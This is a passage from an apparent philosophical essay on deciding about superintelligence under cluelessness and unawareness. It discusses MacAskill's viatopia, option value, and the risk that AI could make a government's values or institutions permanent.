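The philosopher would still refuse to help the torturers, and the sadist gives nobody else a reason to change their mind. But MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people who become global dictators are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths. If one of them held power, the fact that nearly everyone else shares a judgement would offer little protection.

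Voters can use shared judgements like these to decide what to avoid, which may rule out more than it seems to. MacAskill once argued that the best futures are much likelier than the worst, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the point about motives but reply that harm is much easier to do than good. Anyone with a car could quickly kill a crowd of pedestrians, but hardly anyone could save as many people as quickly. They also think that the worst pains are more intense than the greatest pleasures. So a terrible future could come about by accident, or as a side effect of something people wanted. They go too far in saying that no technology could do good on the scale that weapons of mass destruction could do harm, since smallpox vaccine has probably saved hundreds of millions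 of lives, though over nearly two centuries.

People also agree that many things, such as health and wealth, are good, but largely because these help them pursue very different aims. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views to walkers who start at the same spot and head in different directions. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Superintelligence would let people pursue their separate aims much further, so they are likely to stop agreeing when they compare the rich and powerful societies that voters find hardest to rank.

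### Helping someone across the road

People can know that one future is worse than another without knowing which policy would prevent it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be, a predicament called *cluelessness*.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference will almost certainly mean a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child and their descendants do then follows partly from the decision to stop, and these effects are far larger than the good done to the old lady.

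The number of people affected grows with each generation, which counts against the hope of some philosophers that such effects fade. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer others who have hoped that the good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total's average distance from zero grows as effects accumulate, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

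Greaves thinks people can still decide sensibly by comparing the expected value of their options. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If the probabilities are equal, the unknown effects make no difference to the expected value of helping. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know nothing about a book's colour, it seems to give "red" a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's.

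She calls such cases *simple* and contrasts them with *complex* ones, in which people have reasons to expect large effects in each direction and cannot weigh them against each other. Allowing superintelligence is a complex case. It might end most disease, but it might also make a tyranny permanent. Nobody can defend a precise probability for either outcome, and the two are not symmetric, so they don't cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Even if the distinction fails, a decision about superintelligence would be one of the difficult cases wherever such a line was drawn.

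### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People have already thought of cures and tyrannies as possible results of superintelligence, but they may have missed other possibilities. In 1904, people in Iceland built the country's first hydropower plant, though some considered importing coal a serious alternative. The decision now looks right, and one of the best reasons for it is that burning coal warms the planet. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that this reason played no part in the decision, because the people who made it were unaware of the problem. *Unawareness* means being unable to take a possibility into account because one has not thought of it or lacks the concepts to do so.

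People can still suspect that they are missing something. New technologies have often surprised their users, so anyone deciding about a new one should expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson suggest adding a "catch-all" to the list of possible outcomes to stand for whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing. A government might think that reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet would do good in every case it can describe, and still decide against it because of what the catch-all might include.

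The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose a government gives a 90 percent probability to the outcomes it can describe, and thinks that in those cases allowing superintelligence would be 10 points better, on average, than banning it. Let c be the average advantage of allowing it in the remaining cases. The expected advantage is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × c = 9 + 0.1c

Allowing it is better only if c is above −90. If the catch-all has a probability of 5 percent instead of 10, c only has to be above −190. The government has no evidence that would settle either the probability or the value of c.

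This makes unawareness the harder problem here. In an ordinary complex case, people can describe each outcome and say how good or bad it would be, even if they don't know how likely it is. MacIntyre's story of the wheel shows that they can't do this for an outcome that depends on radically new ideas, and a superintelligence would be built largely to have new ideas.

Steele and Stefánsson think that people often can compare options despite all this. Someone can reasonably choose a film festival over an evening at home partly in the hope of discovering kinds of film they have never heard of. But they have been to festivals before, or know people who have. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is much more pessimistic about anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*,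 restates the argument roughly as follows:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would judge its total consequences better.
2. If their understanding of those consequences is too coarse, they have no reason to expect such a reasoner to favour either action.
3. Because of unawareness, their understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.
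4. So nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other.

Some critics find the conclusion so incredible that they would sooner give up a premise. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has the best total consequences over all of time, so intuition is a poor guide. Another objection is that people also miss possibilities in everyday decisions without being clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni considers the difference one of degree, since people understand everyday life much better and can check how their decisions turned out. MacAskill thinks unknown effects cancel in expectation. But people would change their estimates if someone discovered a new danger of superintelligence, and DiGiovanni takes this to show that the unknown effects were never exactly balanced.

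The third premise seems the weakest, because it covers every action, however modest. But even if the argument succeeds, honesty and compassion can still guide people, as DiGiovanni accepts. Most voters also care much more about their own families and the next few decades than about all of time. That narrower concern makes policies easier to compare, but it helps less with superintelligence than with most policies, because superintelligence could bring possibilities nobody has thought of within those same decades.

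### Setting the unknown aside

One response is to ignore the effects you are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) works out two ways of doing so. In the "bottom-up" version, you set aside each person for whom you can't tell which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else (Impartial Partially, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, 2026). A surgeon deciding whether to remove a child's cataract can therefore count the benefit to the child and leave out the unknown effects on people in the year 3000. In the "top-down" version, you look for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better.

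Both versions can rank options in a circle, as Temkin's examples do. Kollin and colleagues argue that people who extend the method sensibly to a series of choices will not end up worse off by following these circular rankings. The bottom-up version is also flawed because it can favour an option that would do less good than another however events turned out. Both versions tend to favour helping people soon over trying to improve the distant future.

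Bracketing suits the surgeon better than it suits voters deciding about superintelligence. People alive today might live for centuries or die within a few years, so voters may be clueless about how their decision would affect even them. If voters have to set everyone aside, they have no effects left to add up.

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, held a contest for the best criticisms of cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an attack on the unawareness argument, but the judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds much. Their verdict is only weak evidence for the argument, since two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton.

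### A place on the way

People who don't know which future to aim for can still try to reach a position from which they could judge better. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for an intermediate society that is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) sets out his case for aiming for such a society. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life has good reason to get an education.

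MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older ways of thinking about the future. The first, *utopianism*, is to work out the ideal society and aim for it. He objects that every generation has had people who felt sure they knew what a perfect society would be like, and that their descendants have found their ideas plainly wrong. People today have no reason to think they are the exception, so any utopia they designed would probably appal wiser descendants.

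One could reply that old utopias often got some things right. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has a six-hour working day and religious toleration, but also slaves. If More had built his island, later islanders would have wanted to keep the short working day and the toleration but free the slaves. The argument therefore works best against plans that nobody can revise. It also relies on people today being better judges than More, which someone judging by More's values would deny.

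*Piecemeal reform*, which Popper recommended as "piecemeal engineering", means dealing with the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill sees much to admire in it, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. For example, a government might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down so that people have time to become wiser and better organised. A defender of Popper could say that his method does set priorities, because it puts the worst evils first. That may be enough to rank famine above traffic jams, but it is harder to rank a disease that is killing people now against a tyranny that may never come. Piecemeal reform also depends on seeing how one reform works before trying the next. If a century of change took ten years, the results might arrive too late to be useful.

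MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, had earlier proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. The four approaches ask people to know different things in advance:

| Approach | What society should do | What people must already know |
|---|---|---|
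| Utopianism | Design the ideal society and build it | What the ideal society is |
| Piecemeal reform | Solve the most urgent problem, then the next | Which problem is most urgent |
| Long reflection | Become safe, then work out where to go | How to stay safe and argue well |
| Viatopia | Acquire what helps with almost any aim | What helps with almost any aim |

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether reflection should ever end. A society that finished reflecting might settle on a future that seemed magnificent but was rather narrow, and be unable to see this. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, describes an approach in which people reflect carefully at every step instead of trying to answer everything at once. That seems safer, though a society that always treated its answers as provisional might never make the commitments that some good futures need.

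Another reader objects that "we" have never agreed on where to go, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. Arel answers that most people don't insist on the best possible life and might support viatopia if it made their own lives comfortable. Arel also hopes AI companies will help, partly because their leaders have publicly promised to benefit humanity, but admits that competition may be leading the companies to do otherwise.

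### Useful for whom?

MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would contain. *Primary goods* are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and advanced technology, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

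Most of MacAskill's list would appeal to a citizen of Leeds, but a monk in the villager's time might have seen abundance as a temptation and open argument about God as a danger to souls. Nagel similarly argued in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods serve individualistic ways of life better than communal ones. MacAskill calls his list provisional, but he would revise it through reflection and open debate, a method that comes from the same outlook as the list.

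He could reply that nobody has to use these goods, since a rich society can have monasteries and a monk can ignore a debate. But new options change what people expect of one another, as email did, and a village that depends on everyone's labour may not survive once its young people can live comfortably without working. Some items on the list also assume more than others about how people want to live. Avoiding war and catastrophe would help a monk nearly as much as a merchant, while abundance and advanced technology help some ways of life and undermine others.

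### The price of waiting

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to choose later, when one may know more. Suppose a transformation of society is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and going without it is worth 0. If people commit to it now, its expected value is 0. If they first find out which it is, they can accept the good version and refuse the bad one, which gives

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

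So waiting is worth up to 50 points of cost. If their investigation gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth

0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 20

If it is no better than tossing a coin, waiting is worth nothing.

The people harmed by the delay may not be the ones who benefit from it. Around 60 million people die every year, and some of those who died during a long reflection might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner. A dying woman could fairly ask why she should give up her chance of a cure so that her great-grandchildren can choose more wisely. One reply is that hurrying would also expose her to the risk of a disaster. Another is that society can keep its options open without stopping everything. Arel would speed up uses of AI in medicine and education while slowing down the most dangerous ones, though this assumes that the cures can be developed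 without the systems that make the dangers possible.

The calculation also assumes that later people will choose better. Steele and Stefánsson discuss someone who wants to go to the beach but expects to prefer staying at home once they have learned more. It would seem irrational to pay now to make staying at home impossible, because that would stop them from acting on what they learn. But a man who remembers the sleepless nights of early parenthood may sensibly have a vasectomy, because he expects to forget how bad they were. Voters who think their descendants will simply know more should leave them free to choose. If they expect superintelligence to change people's values too, as it changed the contented miners' values, they have some reason to restrict their descendants' choices.

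### Who keeps the door open?

Someone has to keep options open. If a rival tried to seize control of the world while one country spent fifty years reflecting, somebody would have to stop the rival. Whoever could do that might also have enough power to impose their own future.

In an earlier book, MacAskill recognised a version of this problem, which he called the lock-in paradox. He argued that people have to make some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, permanent to prevent values from being locked in more completely. Persson and Savulescu add that tolerance leaves room for intolerant movements, which may grow strong enough to end it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson worries about the central power that MacAskill's approach would require.

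Defenders of viatopia can answer that power need not be concentrated in one place. Several countries could check one another and make agreements that expire on a fixed date unless everyone renews them. MacAskill proposes such temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. But an expiry date helps only if those who benefit from the agreement cannot change it, and a government with superintelligent advisers might find a way to change it.

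### Ten years, then twenty

Past rulers have wanted *lock-in*, which would make their institutions or values very hard to change for a very long time. They failed because they died, their children disagreed with them, their officials grew disloyal, or new inventions or foreign armies upset their plans. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

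MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. The government would store copies of the system in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever the working systems learned something new, it could start up the original, ask it what the constitution meant, and check that the working systems still had the same aims as the original.

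Other technologies could have the same effect. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who could choose their own beliefs might make themselves permanently certain of their religion. A ruler who could design the next generation could make its members love the regime, and would not need secret police.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could come soon, because AI might produce these technologies within years or decades and also concentrate power in one country or alliance. A government would not need all of them at the start. It might reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity" by using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty.

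Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each. Its chance of staying in power for ten periods, or 10,230 years, is only about 35 percent. But if the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, its chance of staying in power forever is about 81 percent.

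If voters can reverse a mistake, the harm is limited to the years before they do. Blackford's moderate steps, piecemeal reform and option value all depend on somebody being able to notice a mistake and correct it. Lock-in could remove both abilities, since citizens designed to approve of their society would see nothing to correct. So a future that looks slightly better than another on average may be the worse choice if it is much harder to leave.

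People could lock in only the judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as a ban on torture. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values unprotected can look reckless, because fascists might take over later, but he warns that a few minimal norms could lead to much more extensive lock-in. Somebody would have to enforce the ban and decide what counts as torture, perhaps for beings that do not exist yet.

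The framers of the US Constitution show how such protection can go wrong. They barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. Fortunately, that protection expired, and they left a procedure for amending nearly everything else, which later generations used to abolish slavery, though only after a civil war. MacAskill suggests that the framers may influence even the very distant future, if America builds superintelligence first and bases lasting institutions on their liberal ideas.

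### Can anyone steer that far?

Nearly everything people have tried to make permanent has changed, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can choose the values of the distant future. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He expects the variance in possible values for the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

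Hanson finds this implausible. He thinks that for values to last everywhere, one power would have to take over and impose its will for ever. The only serious account of how this could happen, in his view, is a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he doubts. Even then, he thinks that power would probably meet rival alien civilisations in about a billion years. That is a good objection to "for ever", but a voter has little reason to be comforted by a tyranny that might last a billion years.

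DiGiovanni's doubt is more troubling because it remains even if lock-in is near. People who try to prevent one kind of lock-in may bring about another. A campaign to slow AI in democracies, for instance, might let a dictatorship build superintelligence first, while a campaign to speed it up might lead to systems that nobody can control. Judging that permanent tyranny would be terrible is easier than judging which campaign makes it less likely.

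Persson and Savulescu doubt that enough people would try to make the distant future a leading aim of every society, because most people care far more about their families and the near future than about strangers in the year 3000. Persson and Savulescu therefore recommend moral enhancement, including biological treatments that would make people less partial. Whoever designed those treatments would choose the values of later generations.
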